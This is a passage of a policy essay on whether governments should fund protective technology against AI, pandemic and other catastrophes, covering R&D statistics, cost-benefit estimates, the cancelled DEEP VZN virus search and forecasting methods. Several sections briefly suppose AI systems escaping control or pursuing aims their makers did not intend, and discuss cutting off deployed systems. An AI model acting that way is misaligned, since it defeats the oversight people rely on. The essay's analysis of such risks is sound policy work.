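Some government support for technology isn't counted as public R&D. If a company spends $100 million on research and a tax credit returns $10 million of it, NCSES still counts the full $100 million as business funding. A country that replaced grants with tax credits could therefore appear to be cutting its support for research even if the support cost it just as much. However, companies would choose the projects, so the government would have less influence over the direction of technology. The OECD tracks tax relief separately, and its latest figure for the OECD as a whole is for 2022.

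R&D figures also leave out ordinary purchases. When an agency hires a company to design a new satellite, the work counts as R&D, but when it buys ten finished satellites, the purchase does not. Loans and subsidies for factories are excluded too. A footnote in *Plurality* mentions a bill that the US Senate passed in 2021 with $52 billion for semiconductor research and development. Congress enacted a package of about that size in 2022, but most of the money was for building and equipping factories. Most of this large public investment in the hardware behind AI would therefore not appear in a chart of research spending.

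Defence research, by contrast, is mostly included in the federal R&D figures. The Defense Department made half of all federal R&D commitments in the 2024 fiscal year. Since 2016 NCSES has excluded some of the late-stage work that federal agencies do to prepare a product for full production after the experimental stage. The excluded work was worth between $5 billion and $7 billion a year from 2016 to 2018, so reported federal R&D is slightly lower than it would have been under the old definition.

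Running a digital service is not R&D either, so research statistics would leave out most of what a central bank spends on a payment system. They would also leave out most public support for existing software. Weyl and Tang complain that Mastodon, a nonprofit social network, received only a few hundred thousand dollars of public money. That is a fair example of how little some governments spend on digital public services, but it isn't evidence of how much they spend on research.

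### Who pays for software and AI?

The book's claim that private companies now lead in information technology is better supported. Businesses in the United States carried out $302 billion of R&D on software in 2023 and $65 billion on AI, though the two categories can overlap. Federal funding for R&D of every kind was about $172 billion that year, less than the business total for software alone.

Spending 1% of GDP on digital research and infrastructure, as the book proposes, would therefore cost the United States more than one and a half times as much as all federally funded R&D does now.

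The R&D figures also understate what companies put into AI. They leave out most capital spending, such as computers and buildings, and AI depends heavily on large data centres. But it would be misleading to add the full cost of those data centres to private research spending and compare the total with public grants. Companies may use the same computers to train a new model one month and serve paying customers the next. They also expect to earn the money back, which a government laboratory usually does not.

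### Did OpenAI's founders ask the government first?

The book cites only one source, Ezra Klein's June 2021 *New York Times* interview with Altman, for its story that OpenAI's founders turned to private money only after governments refused them. The footnote cites nothing from Musk, the other founder in the story.

If the book summarises him correctly, Altman's account is reasonable evidence that OpenAI's founders approached somebody in government, because he was directly involved. But he was describing events from more than five years earlier, and the story suited his company. By 2021 OpenAI had a profit-making arm and a $1 billion investment from Microsoft, and critics of this change might forgive it more easily if the government had refused to help.

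The book also leaves out that OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit, with pledges from wealthy donors. It did not create its profit-making arm until 2019. Public money was therefore not the only alternative to investors seeking a return.

The timing makes a refusal plausible, since federal R&D funding in 2015 was about 14% below its 2009 level after inflation. Even so, the government funded well over $100 billion of R&D that year. Research agencies reject many proposals even in good years, and a new laboratory with no results would have been a risky choice. The book does not say which agency refused, how much the founders wanted or what reasons officials gave. An application, an official reply or an official's recollection would help to show whether this was a missed opportunity or a sensible decision about a weak proposal. Without such evidence, the story does not show that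 democracies had given up on AI, much less that a publicly funded OpenAI would have been safer.

### How much of the money pays for protection?

These statistics do not show how much public research money goes to protective work. The OECD sorts budgets by broad purpose, such as health, defence or energy. A health budget can fund a vaccine against a possible pandemic virus or a treatment for arthritis, and a defence budget can fund better missiles or sensors that detect a biological attack. NCSES sorts federal R&D by scientific field, which has the same problem. Life sciences received $46 billion of federal commitments in the 2024 fiscal year, which could include both the gain-of-function experiments that some biologists fear and work on vaccines that might be needed after an accident.

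Few protective programmes have separate budgets, and those that do give only a rough sense of scale. The United States spends roughly $5 billion to $6 billion a year on biodefence, equal to about 3% of the $194 billion that federal agencies committed to R&D in the 2024 fiscal year. The share spent on biodefence research is smaller, because the money also buys stockpiles and pays for emergency staff. For AI, Congress allowed the American safety institute $10 million in 2024, about one dollar for every $6,500 of AI R&D that companies had carried out the year before. This figure excludes the AI safety research that other agencies and the companies themselves fund.

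For a better estimate, officials would have to label each grant by its purpose. Many would be hard to label because, like time on a public research computer, they can serve either purpose.

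## Should public money build infrastructure for technologies that could cause a catastrophe?

Even an exact count of protective spending would not settle whether governments should spend more. Advocates of more public money for AI, biology or payments have different reasons, and these support different kinds of spending.

### Four arguments for public funding

A company that makes its AI model safer, or a laboratory that prevents a leak, protects millions of people who pay it nothing. Economists call such protection a public good, and they expect markets to supply too little of it. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014), a policy brief by seven researchers, mostly at Oxford, adds that the shortage is worse when the danger is unfamiliar. In an ordinary market, a few investors who take a danger seriously can move prices. But nobody trades protection from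 a global catastrophe, so governments must agree on how serious the danger is before they can share the cost of preventing it.

IFP's *Preparing for Launch* (Fist, Burga and Hwang, 2025) applies this argument to AI. It argues that leading companies have some reason to prevent misuse of their models, but that the harm to the public could be far larger than any loss to the company. It estimates that research on preventing misuse and misalignment (AI pursuing aims its makers did not intend) made up about 2% of AI papers and received roughly $100 million a year. The difference between private and public losses is a good reason to expect too little of this research, though the small share doesn't prove a shortage, since nobody knows the right amount.

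Dean Ball, an American policy writer who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, wants public money to buy computers so that independent researchers can keep up with companies. In 2024 he wrote in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that Stanford had several hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips, while Meta expected to have 350,000 by the end of that year. The leading companies were also publishing less, so outsiders knew less about how the models worked and how well people could control them. Ball, who thinks governments should build more and regulate less, supports the National AI Research Resource, a federal programme to give researchers computing power. Its planners estimated its full cost at $2.6 billion over six years.

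That is about $430 million a year, or less than 1% of what American companies spent on AI R&D in 2023. It would pay for many useful experiments on published models. But even with plenty of computers, a researcher cannot check a company's claims about a private model without access to it, and the company can refuse access unless a law requires it.

Plurality argues that public investment should give citizens a say in what gets built. Its policy chapter quotes J.C.R. Licklider, who led the research office behind ARPANET, as wanting to give the public "the means to enter into the decision-making processes" about computing. Its best example is Taiwan's Presidential Hackathon, which began in 2018. The public helps choose 20 teams by quadratic voting, in which each extra vote for the same project uses more of a voter's credits than the last. The president then promises five teams support in the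 next year's budget.

Putting a project to a vote works when voters can inspect it, as with a network of pollution sensors. This would be harder for pathogen research or a classified test of an AI model, because officials would have to withhold some of the facts. Public ownership also does not guarantee public control. Most members of Congress did not know what the Manhattan Project was for until the United States dropped the bomb.

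The last argument is that the state can pay for defences before anybody needs them. IFP stresses that the order of inventions can matter as much as the inventions themselves. AI might help somebody design a virus or help a health agency detect one, and public money can speed up the second use. The essay's main precedent is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that helped to produce Covid-19 vaccines within months. It shows that a government can speed up a defence, but the funding came after the virus had spread around the world, so it doesn't show that a government will pay in advance.

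### Plurality's trillion dollars a year

Plurality proposes much more spending than Ball or IFP. Its target of 1% of GDP, which governments and charities would share, comes to nearly $1 trillion a year worldwide. The book estimates that this would increase public investment at least a hundredfold. International networks would direct the money, and much of it would go to open-source and nonprofit developers. By the book's estimate, open-source communities have probably received less than $2 billion from known sources in their history.

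To pay for this, the book suggests new taxes on things such as online advertising, digital currencies, companies that rely on gig workers, and profits from AI models trained on unlicensed public data. It also suggests taxing large concentrations of computing power, partly to discourage companies from accumulating enough to train dangerous models outside public oversight. This tax is the part of the plan most clearly connected to catastrophic risk, but a company that expects a model to earn billions might simply pay it.

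The paper acknowledges that such taxes may look politically impossible, but cites the American petrol tax, which truckers accepted once politicians had set the money aside for roads.

Almost everything the plan would fund is capability infrastructure. Better identity systems and open protocols may be worth having, but they would not detect a new pathogen or stop an AI system from escaping control. Governments could carry out the whole plan and still be unprepared for the catastrophic risks the book describes in an earlier chapter.

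### Shulman and Thornley's calculation

None of these arguments establishes how much protection is worth buying. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley try to answer this with the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies use for road safety and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people.

The analysis requires a price for reducing the risk of death. If people would pay an average of $700 each to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, 10,000 people would together pay $7 million to prevent an average of one death among them. Economists call the $7 million the value of a statistical life. It measures what people will pay for small reductions in risk, not what a particular person's life is worth.

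The calculation then goes as follows:

1. Ord estimates the risks over the next century as 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from full-scale nuclear war. If they are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17%. Spread evenly, that is 1.85% per decade.
2. The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so a catastrophe that killed 5 billion would kill each American with a probability of at least 5/9. An American's chance of dying this way within a decade is therefore about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.
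3. A package of protective measures reduces the decade's risk by 0.1 percentage points, from 1.85% to 1.75%. Among 330 million Americans, this saves about 181,500 lives on average.
4. At $7 million each, the lowest figure in the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
5. Benefits that arrive later count for less. If the government pays everything now and the benefit comes only after ten years, a discount rate of 7% a year reduces it to $646 billion.

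The package would cost less than $400 billion, so it passes the test. About 80% of the years of life it saves would go to Americans already alive, and their share of the benefit alone, $517 billion, exceeds the cost. Shulman and Thornley emphasise this because many arguments about existential risk depend on the enormous number of people who might live in the future. They think a government that acted on those arguments alone would impose sacrifices that voters would reject. Under their test, people would pay only about as much as their own safety is worth to them.

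Most of their assumptions about money are cautious. They consider a cut of 0.5 points more realistic. With that cut, a value of $11.8 million per life, and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

The listed measures add up to about $320 billion, of which about $300 billion is for biology, including protective equipment, prototype vaccines and a network to look for new pathogens in waterways and wastewater. Many of the biological measures come from the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense (2021), which warned that technology was making it easier to modify pathogens. AI safety and governance get up to $10 billion, although AI accounts for more than half of the assumed risk. Shulman and Thornley estimate a single reduction in risk for the whole package, so their result does not show which parts are worth the money.

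### A probability that nobody can measure

In its simplest form, the test is to spend the money if

*cut in probability × people at risk × value per life saved > cost*

Suppose a programme reduces the chance of a catastrophe that would kill everyone in the United States by 0.01 percentage points. If each of the country's 340 million lives is valued at $10 million, the benefit is 0.0001 × 340 million × $10 million, or $340 billion. Only the reduction in probability varies in the table.

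| Cut in probability | Lives saved on average | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points (1 in 1,000) | 340,000 | $3.4 trillion |
| 0.01 points (1 in 10,000) | 34,000 | $340 billion |
| 0.001 points (1 in 100,000) | 3,400 | $34 billion |
| 0.0001 points (1 in 1 million) | 340 | $3.4 billion |

A $100 billion programme would be a bargain if it cut the probability of a catastrophe by 1 in 10,000 and a waste if the cut were only 1 in 100,000. Nobody could tell by observation which cut the programme had achieved, because in either case the decade would almost certainly pass without a catastrophe.

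Shulman and Thornley defend their figure by imagining a huge number of worlds that all fit the evidence about ours. They claim their package would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of them, which they call "a low bar". Imagining these worlds makes the claim easier to picture but adds no evidence for it. On their cautious assumptions, the package's benefits would equal its cost if it prevented a catastrophe in about 1 in 1,600 worlds. If the true number is 1 in 10,000, the government would spend $400 billion for a benefit of about $65 billion.

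On the same assumptions, someone who put the decade's risk at 0.05% would have to reject the package even if it removed the risk completely. Disagreement about the package is therefore mostly about Ord's estimates and how much of the danger governments can remove.

The Oxford brief instead valued all future economic output at $2,000 trillion and assumed a 10% chance of losing a tenth of it during the century, which made protection worth at least $200 billion a year. But the 10% estimate came from people at a 2008 conference on global risks, who were probably more worried than most experts.

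Shulman and Thornley's argument for the biological measures is more secure because it is based on a disaster that has happened. One estimate put the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. If such a pandemic occurs about once a century, the chance of one each year is 1%. Reducing that chance to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, and the measures would cost about $30 billion a year.

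The margin is narrow, and a programme that reduced the risk by only a tenth would fail the test. However, the $16 trillion estimate is based on 625,000 American deaths, about half the eventual number, and the calculation leaves out the benefit of preventing anything worse than Covid-19. The $15 return on ordinary disaster preparedness is better supported than either calculation because it comes from recorded damage.

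### DEEP VZN, a virus search that never began

The same arithmetic applies to a programme that makes a catastrophe more likely. In October 2021 the US Agency for International Development (USAID) launched DEEP VZN (Discovery & Exploration of Emerging Pathogens – Viral Zoonoses), which was planned to last five years and cost about $125 million. Viral zoonoses are viral diseases that pass from animals to people. Washington State University, which led the project, said it would help partner countries detect and study unknown viruses safely (WSU, 2021).

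Researchers hoped to collect more than 800,000 samples, mostly from wildlife, as the University of Washington, one of the partners, announced. They would look for new members of three families of virus, including coronaviruses, in up to 12 countries, according to PATH's *USAID announces new five-year project to detect unknown viruses with pandemic potential*. The idea was to find dangerous viruses before they reached people, so that governments could prevent outbreaks or respond to them sooner. USAID had already spent about $200 million on an earlier programme, Predict, which began in 2009, according to PreventionWeb's *Can we stop the next pandemic by seeking out deadly viruses in the wild?*

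Critics worried about accidents, since a researcher who handles wild animals or their viruses can get infected. They also worried about misuse. Esvelt (2021), a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told a House subcommittee in *Pandemic virus prediction and the proliferation of accessible weapons of mass destruction* that once scientists had shown a particular virus could cause a pandemic, anybody able to make it would have a weapon. He estimated that thousands of people would have the skill. He also doubted the benefits, because researchers were unlikely to pick the virus that caused the next pandemic, and because Moderna had designed its Covid-19 vaccine in less than two days, so identifying a virus years earlier would save little time.

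Esvelt suggested a way to decide without settling every dispute about the science. He would assume that the research works perfectly, causes no accidents and prevents every natural pandemic, then ask whether that would be worth giving thousands of people the means to start several pandemics at once. He argued that if the answer is even uncertain, the government should not fund the work. This standard is demanding and depends heavily on his estimate of how many people could and would misuse the results. He wanted to move the money to early warning without cutting the overall budget.

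Supporters of virus collection also had a reasonable case. GAO's *Virus Field Research* (2024) found that the research had helped governments respond to outbreaks and had some predictive value. Scientists also need field samples for the models they use to forecast outbreaks. But the auditors found it difficult to establish how much the research had helped prevent outbreaks, the main promise of DEEP VZN.

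Two White House biosecurity officials, Jason Matheny and Daniel Gastfriend, privately advised the head of USAID to end the programme in December 2021, two months after its launch. BMJ Group's *Move follows concerns that the $125 million dollar project could inadvertently ignite a pandemic* reports that she ordered a review instead. USAID told Senate staff in July 2023 that it was closing the programme, and a journalist made this public that September. The agency said the decision reflected "the relative risks and impact of our programming". No field work had begun, and USAID had allocated only about 10% of the money, according to Fronteras Desk's *USAID virus monitoring program gets canceled*.

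Suppose DEEP VZN would have changed the chance of a pandemic as costly as Covid-19 by 1 in 100,000. At a cost of $16 trillion per pandemic, the expected benefit or harm would have been $160 million, more than the programme's whole budget. No study could measure such a small change, or even show whether it was an increase or a decrease.

The end of DEEP VZN shows that officials can call a programme protective while other experts in the same government think it might cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. It also shows that a democracy can stop such a programme before any harm occurs. In this case, however, the decisive arguments took place in private, and the programme's end does not prove that the critics were right.

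### Other ways public money can go wrong

Public money can speed up a dangerous technology even if nobody misuses the results. For example, students who learn to train large models on a public research computer may then join the companies that build the most powerful ones. Supporters can reply that public spending on AI is tiny compared with private spending, so it would do little to speed up AI. But a programme that small may also do little to change AI's direction, and the reply would not apply to spending on the scale that Plurality proposes.

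Public funding can also give more people access to dangerous technology. Plurality calls for the results of most public investment to be open to everyone, which suits a payment protocol much better than a powerful AI model. The book accepts that OpenAI and Anthropic have "legitimate concerns" about making their models freely available. A government could keep the most sensitive results secret, but then outsiders could not check them, and independent checking was one of the reasons for public funding.

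Rivalry between states is a harder problem. IFP argues that only the United States and China can realistically shape AI and that the American government should use its lead while it lasts. Chinese officials could use the same reasoning to justify spending more. Shulman and Thornley warn that countries racing to build advanced AI may take less care. Protective spending is less likely to cause such a race, because China would also benefit if an American laboratory detected a new virus early. Countries can also share the cost. A $1 trillion measure that reduced global risk by 0.1 points would be too expensive for the United States alone on the cautious assumptions, but worthwhile for a group of countries.

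Companies may also capture the money. The pilot of the National AI Research Resource subsidises researchers' use of American companies' cloud computers, and some of those companies develop or sell AI models themselves. Ball wants the government to own some computers, mainly because renting costs more in the long run, but ownership would also make researchers less dependent on the industry. The earmarked taxes in Plurality could create a similar problem. Truckers supported the petrol tax because it paid for roads they used, and technology companies that paid for digital infrastructure would expect it to suit them.

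Some of the money will be wasted, as BioWatch's 149 false alarms suggest. IFP, which supports more public investment, reports that American researchers can wait up to 20 months for a grant and that leading scientists spend almost half their time on grant paperwork. It wants agencies to give faster and more flexible awards. Until they do, a hundredfold increase in public spending on digital technology would probably buy much less than its size suggests.

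### Should protective technologies come first?

Differential technology development, a principle that the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002, is meant to provide the benefits of public research without most of these dangers. Governments and researchers would advance protective technologies and hold back dangerous ones, so that the protection arrived first. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, gives the example of missile defence. The effect of a working shield would depend greatly on whether it appeared before or after many countries had long-range missiles.

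The principle works only if people can tell which technologies are protective. The mathematician John von Neumann doubted that they could in a 1955 essay that both Nielsen and IFP quote. He wrote that useful and harmful techniques are so close together that it is "never possible to separate the lions from the lambs".

The example of software security partly supports his view, since an AI system that finds a flaw for a defender can find the same flaw for an attacker. But defenders can often distribute a repair quickly, so it helps if they get the system before attackers do. IFP thinks advancing defensive uses may be enough in this field. It also warns that slow government purchasing could delay repairs to the software that runs critical infrastructure. Officials could fix that purchasing problem now.

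Some biological technologies are easier to classify. Better masks and systems that disinfect indoor air, for example, give an attacker very little help. Getting such protection to people faster than a disease spreads is difficult, so IFP also wants controls on the supply of synthetic DNA. Virus discovery is much harder to classify, as the argument over DEEP VZN shows.

Research on controlling AI is also dual-use. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers, partly to make AI safer. It also helped OpenAI turn a language model into ChatGPT, which started a commercial race. Better control protects people from AI with aims of its own, but Nielsen argues that a system that obeyed its operator perfectly could still do enormous damage if the operator wanted it to.

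Von Neumann was therefore too pessimistic about masks but roughly right about AI. A government can still use the principle if it judges each project by who gains most from the result and how quickly defenders can use it, since not every project with "safety" or "preparedness" in its title is safe to fund.

IFP makes a different criticism, that the original principle considers only risk and neglects the harm of delaying useful technology. It cites an estimate that a set of achievable medical technologies, including better malaria and tuberculosis vaccines, would save about 3.6 million lives a year. It also argues that governments can pay for protection too early. Proving mathematically that all critical software is secure would be extremely expensive today, but future AI systems might make it cheap. In such cases, IFP would first fund measurements of what AI can do, so that officials know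 when to act.

### Regulation, liability and deciding not to build

Public funding can't stop a reckless company that doesn't need the money. Regulation can, but it can't produce a vaccine that nobody has invented. Plurality says that without public investment, regulators will always be "playing catch up" with private developers, and Ball thinks that laws dictating how a general-purpose technology should turn out are almost always a mistake. Neither argument counts against incident reporting or official testing, which also need public money to pay people to read the reports and run the tests.

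Liability makes whoever causes harm pay for it. In theory, this gives companies the right incentive without requiring officials to know which precautions are best. The Future of Humanity Institute brief proposes requiring research institutes in dangerous fields to insure against catastrophic accidents. Insurers would then charge careless laboratories more, and some dangerous projects would become too expensive.

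The threat of a lawsuit is a weak deterrent against catastrophe because no defendant could pay for the damage. A laboratory worth $500 million that started a $16 trillion pandemic could cover about 0.003% of the harm. Insurers couldn't pay either, and they would have no past cases to help them set a price. After an extinction, nobody would be left to sue or be sued. Liability is therefore useful for accidents that a company can survive, including many that might be early signs of worse ones.

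Governments can also decide that nobody should build a particular technology. Nielsen thinks there may be weapons so easy to make and so hard to defend against that the only protection is to avoid the research that leads to them. Paying for defences against such weapons would achieve little.

Withdrawing public money works best when few others can or want to continue the work. Esvelt argued that the United States was the largest funder of pandemic virus prediction, that terrorists lacked the skill to do it, and that other powerful states had little reason to try. If so, withdrawing American money would stop most of the work for some years. The American government can't stop AI development by withdrawing research grants, because private companies pay for most of it. Halting AI development would require binding rules for companies and probably an agreement with China.

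In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to develop the capacity to "pace", or slow down, AI research done by AI, according to *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026). Officials would need their own experts and measurements to do this, so even a policy of restraint would require some public infrastructure.

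### Which side is right about AI, biology and payments?

The case for public money in AI is good when the money pays for testing, safety research and repairs to vulnerable software, and when researchers can examine the models that matter. The case is weaker if the government hands out computing time regardless of purpose or justifies the programme as a way to beat China. Opponents are right to object to a large public effort to build more capable models, unless there is good reason to think it would replace private development rather than add to it. People who believe that nobody yet knows how to control such models should prefer binding limits, since public money alone would not make companies wait until someone does.

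The case for much more protective spending is strongest in biology. Pandemics happen often enough that the calculation based on Covid-19 avoids most of the guesswork about extinction. Masks, air disinfection and wastewater monitoring are also useful whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. The critics' argument applies to research that would identify new ways to cause a pandemic. No government can take back the results once they are public, so anyone who wants to fund such research should have to show that its benefits are large and cannot be achieved more safely.

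A government can evaluate a payment system like Pix without estimating the chance of a catastrophe, by comparing its cost with the fees it saves and the number of people who use it. Public infrastructure is justified where many people lack a cheap way to pay, but not where it would be a new currency that attracts few users or drains deposits from banks. Regulation and liability also work better for payments than for AI or biology, because issuers can hold reserves against losses and courts can measure those losses. A government worried about a run on stablecoins should therefore start with regulation.

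## Which forecasting and planning methods work for events that have never happened?

The case for spending heavily on protection depends on how likely a catastrophe is, and Shulman and Thornley took their probabilities from one philosopher's judgement. Researchers have a way to test such judgement that works well for ordinary events but badly for events that have never happened, so some planners try to do without probabilities.

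### How a tournament scores its forecasters

In a forecasting tournament, many people give probabilities for the same questions, such as whether a president will leave office by a certain date. Once the organisers know the answers, they score each forecast, usually with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better.

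Suppose a forecaster gives five events an 80% chance each, and four of them happen. Each of those four adds (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and the fifth adds (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64. The average is (4 × 0.04 + 0.64) / 5 = 0.16. Saying 50% every time would score 0.25, and saying 100% every time would score 0.20. Exaggerating doesn't improve the expected score, because a forecaster who believes the chance is 80% can expect the best (lowest) score by saying 80%.

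The best-known forecasting tournament ran from 2011 to 2015, with five teams and funding from IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers and won so clearly that IARPA dropped the other teams after two years. The project called its top 2% of forecasters "superforecasters", and most of them did well again the following year, so luck alone doesn't explain their results. Brief training in probability, working in teams, and giving more weight to forecasters with good records all improved accuracy.

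There is weaker evidence for the popular claim that these volunteers beat professional analysts who had access to classified information. On questions both groups answered, the project's best method of combining forecasts was about a third more accurate than a prediction market of intelligence analysts. But Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin pointed out in a 2022 review that the groups had combined their forecasts differently. When the volunteers also traded in a market, they did about as well as the analysts. Most of the questions closed within a year, so the tournament provides no evidence of skill at forecasting decades ahead.

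Governments made limited use of these results. The American agencies ran their internal prediction market for about ten years and closed it in 2020, the same year Britain opened a forecasting platform for its own officials. Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting?* (2026) describes a June 2026 conference session at which Tetlock and other scholars were still discussing how forecasts could help policymakers.

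### Why a century without disaster proves little

Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe at 3% a year and another at 0.1%. If nothing happens this year, their Brier scores are 0.0009 and 0.000001. Both are close to the perfect score of 0, and the difference would be too small to notice once the scores were averaged with those from a few ordinary questions.

Comparing how well each forecast predicted the quiet year uses the evidence more efficiently, but progress is still slow. The first forecaster gave a quiet year a probability of 97%, and the second gave it 99.9%. Each quiet year therefore favours the second by 0.999 / 0.97, or about 1.03 to 1. The number of quiet years, *n*, needed to favour the second by 20 to 1 is

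(0.999 / 0.97)ⁿ = 20, so *n* = ln 20 / ln(0.999 / 0.97) ≈ 102.

One catastrophe would favour the first forecaster by 30 to 1 (3% divided by 0.1%) and outweigh the evidence from the whole century. Smaller risks take longer to test, and distinguishing a forecast of 0.1% from one of 0.01% by the same standard would take about 3,300 years without a catastrophe.

The calculation also works only if the risk stays the same from year to year. That is a reasonable assumption for asteroids but not for AI, because a decade without a catastrophe from weak systems is little evidence about the danger from strong ones. Forecasts of human extinction can't be scored if it happens, because nobody would be alive to score them.

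### The 2022 tournament and its forecasts of AI progress

Researchers can instead score people on related questions that will have answers soon, and hope that skill on those carries over. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped found, tried this in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants included 89 superforecasters, and most of the others were experts on particular dangers. They debated for months and could win prizes for persuasive arguments as well as accuracy.

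The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. They disagreed most about AI. Experts put the chance that it would cause extinction at 3%, and superforecasters put it at 0.38%. For a catastrophe of any kind, defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 9%. Months of argument barely reduced these gaps.

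Some of the short-term questions now have answers. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached it in July 2025. The two forecasts' Brier scores were about 0.95 and 0.84, close to the worst possible score of 1. But across all the short-term questions, the institute found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups, so the results do not show which group to believe about extinction.

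The problem continued after 2022. In 2026, the institute reported that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert on its standing AI panel was substantially underestimating progress. In its survey of April and May 2026, the median date for artificial general intelligence, assuming it arrives before 2100, was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The survey used a demanding definition, under which AI must outperform the best professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

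People can underestimate how fast AI improves without underestimating how dangerous it is. Someone could be wrong about the olympiad but right that engineers will be able to control very capable systems. Still, if a project takes ten years to build and a panel with this record expects it to be needed in twenty, a government should be wary of postponing it.

### What 272 experts agreed on

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and revise their own answers. This is the survey of 272 experts that TechTarget described. It had three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

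For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", covered a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or damage on a civilisational scale to things that are harder to count, such as democracy or privacy. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a more than 10% chance of catastrophic harm if companies and governments added no further precautions.

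Experts rated the risk from AI with dangerous capabilities highest, at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21%. With "pragmatic" precautions, both fell to 12%. The risk from developers racing each other fell by more than half, from 16.6% to 7%. Experts decided for themselves which precautions counted as pragmatic, so these reductions do not measure the effect of any particular policy.

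Nobody can add the 18 risks together either, because the chance of at least one catastrophe depends on how correlated they are. If each had exactly a 10% chance and they were independent, that chance would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If they all tended to happen together, it could be close to the highest single figure, about 22%. Saeri and colleagues expect the risks to be correlated, but they did not ask for a combined probability.

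The definition of catastrophe also explains much of the difference from the 2022 tournament. Tournaments with a threshold such as a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, produced estimates of between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. The Delphi survey's financial threshold was $10 billion in a trial, but the researchers raised it because some of the risks already cost more than that each year.

Expert agreement is useful for deciding what to examine first, and it can show who experts think should act. In this survey, they mostly assigned the main responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and they judged users and the public most exposed. A legislator can use these judgements even if they doubt all of the survey's percentages.

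But agreement can't show that the percentages are right. Experts often read the same papers, and people who see the group's answer may shift their own answers towards it without learning anything new. People who volunteer for a survey of AI risks may also be more worried than their colleagues. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, 163 took part. Experts rated only the risks they were familiar with, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

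The experts did not even agree much on the probability of catastrophe. They differed sharply over how much weight to give the worst outcomes, especially for dangers with no historical record. The published range for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, describes uncertainty about the group's average, not how far apart individual experts were or how far the average might be from the truth.

### When nobody can list the outcomes

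A drug regulator worried about liver damage knows what it looks like and needs to find out how often the drug causes it. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that advanced AI poses a harder problem because analysts have not yet imagined some of the events whose probabilities they want to estimate. Estimates based only on past disasters leave out new kinds of disaster.

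AI is therefore a case of deep uncertainty, in which experts cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model for estimating them. One response is to write scenarios and focus on their effects. In a paper on AI and war, Brookings (2020) calls this "possibilistic thinking" and warns that it has many biases of its own, although it avoids some errors of probabilistic thinking. For example, each added detail makes a scenario less probable, but readers often find a detailed scenario more convincing.

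A planner who picks scenarios by instinct may also pick many that cover the same kind of danger. Twelve of the 15 scenarios the US government once used for national emergency planning were about terrorism, which skewed its list of the capabilities it needed.

### Planning without probabilities

Mengesha and colleagues try to avoid this bias by fixing the dimensions of the scenarios in advance. They cover four kinds of AI crisis: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyber attacks. For each kind, they choose three yes-or-no questions. For loss of control, the questions are whether a few organisations or many have the system, whether the harm is tangible, and whether the AI has been improving itself. The answers can combine in eight ways, and the team looked for a scenario for each. When several fitted, they chose the most severe.

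They then list capabilities a government might need, such as being able to cut off an AI system that is already in use. For each scenario, a rater decides whether the government would need each capability, whether it could be improvised in time, and whether anything else could replace it. The rater also scores the capability's effectiveness and side effects from one to three. None of these steps requires knowing how likely the scenario is.

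Finally, the government chooses a decision rule, and the ratings show in how many scenarios each capability satisfies it.

| Decision rule | A capability counts in a scenario if it… |
|---|---|
| No-regret | helps at least partly, without severe side effects |
| Decisive only | changes the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
| Do no harm | helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
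| Load-bearing | helps at least partly and has no substitute |
| Worst case | meets the load-bearing test in a scenario that threatens humanity's existence |

In a pilot that rated 13 capabilities, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. Under the "decisive only" rule, however, mobilising institutions counted in 4% of scenarios, while cutting off a deployed system counted in 32%. Loss-of-control scenarios could require up to 12 of the 13 capabilities. They also relied much more than biological or cyber scenarios on capabilities that a government could not improvise.

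These results are only an illustration. The pilot rated 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice. The team did most of the rating itself and also tried using language models as raters. A full assessment would cover more than 1,800 pairs of capability and scenario, and having several people rate them would take thousands of judgements. Rankings were similar under different rules, which suggests that a government could start work before settling how much risk it will accept, although part of the similarity arises because all five rules require a capability to have some effect.

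The method also doesn't remove probabilities completely, because counting every scenario equally has the same effect as assuming that they are equally likely. A capability that helps in 20 scenarios will rank above one that helps in eight, even if those eight are much more likely to happen. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of scenarios becomes a hidden form of weighting. Planners also can't tell from the ratings how much money to spend on a capability, or when.

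### Assuming that the attack has happened

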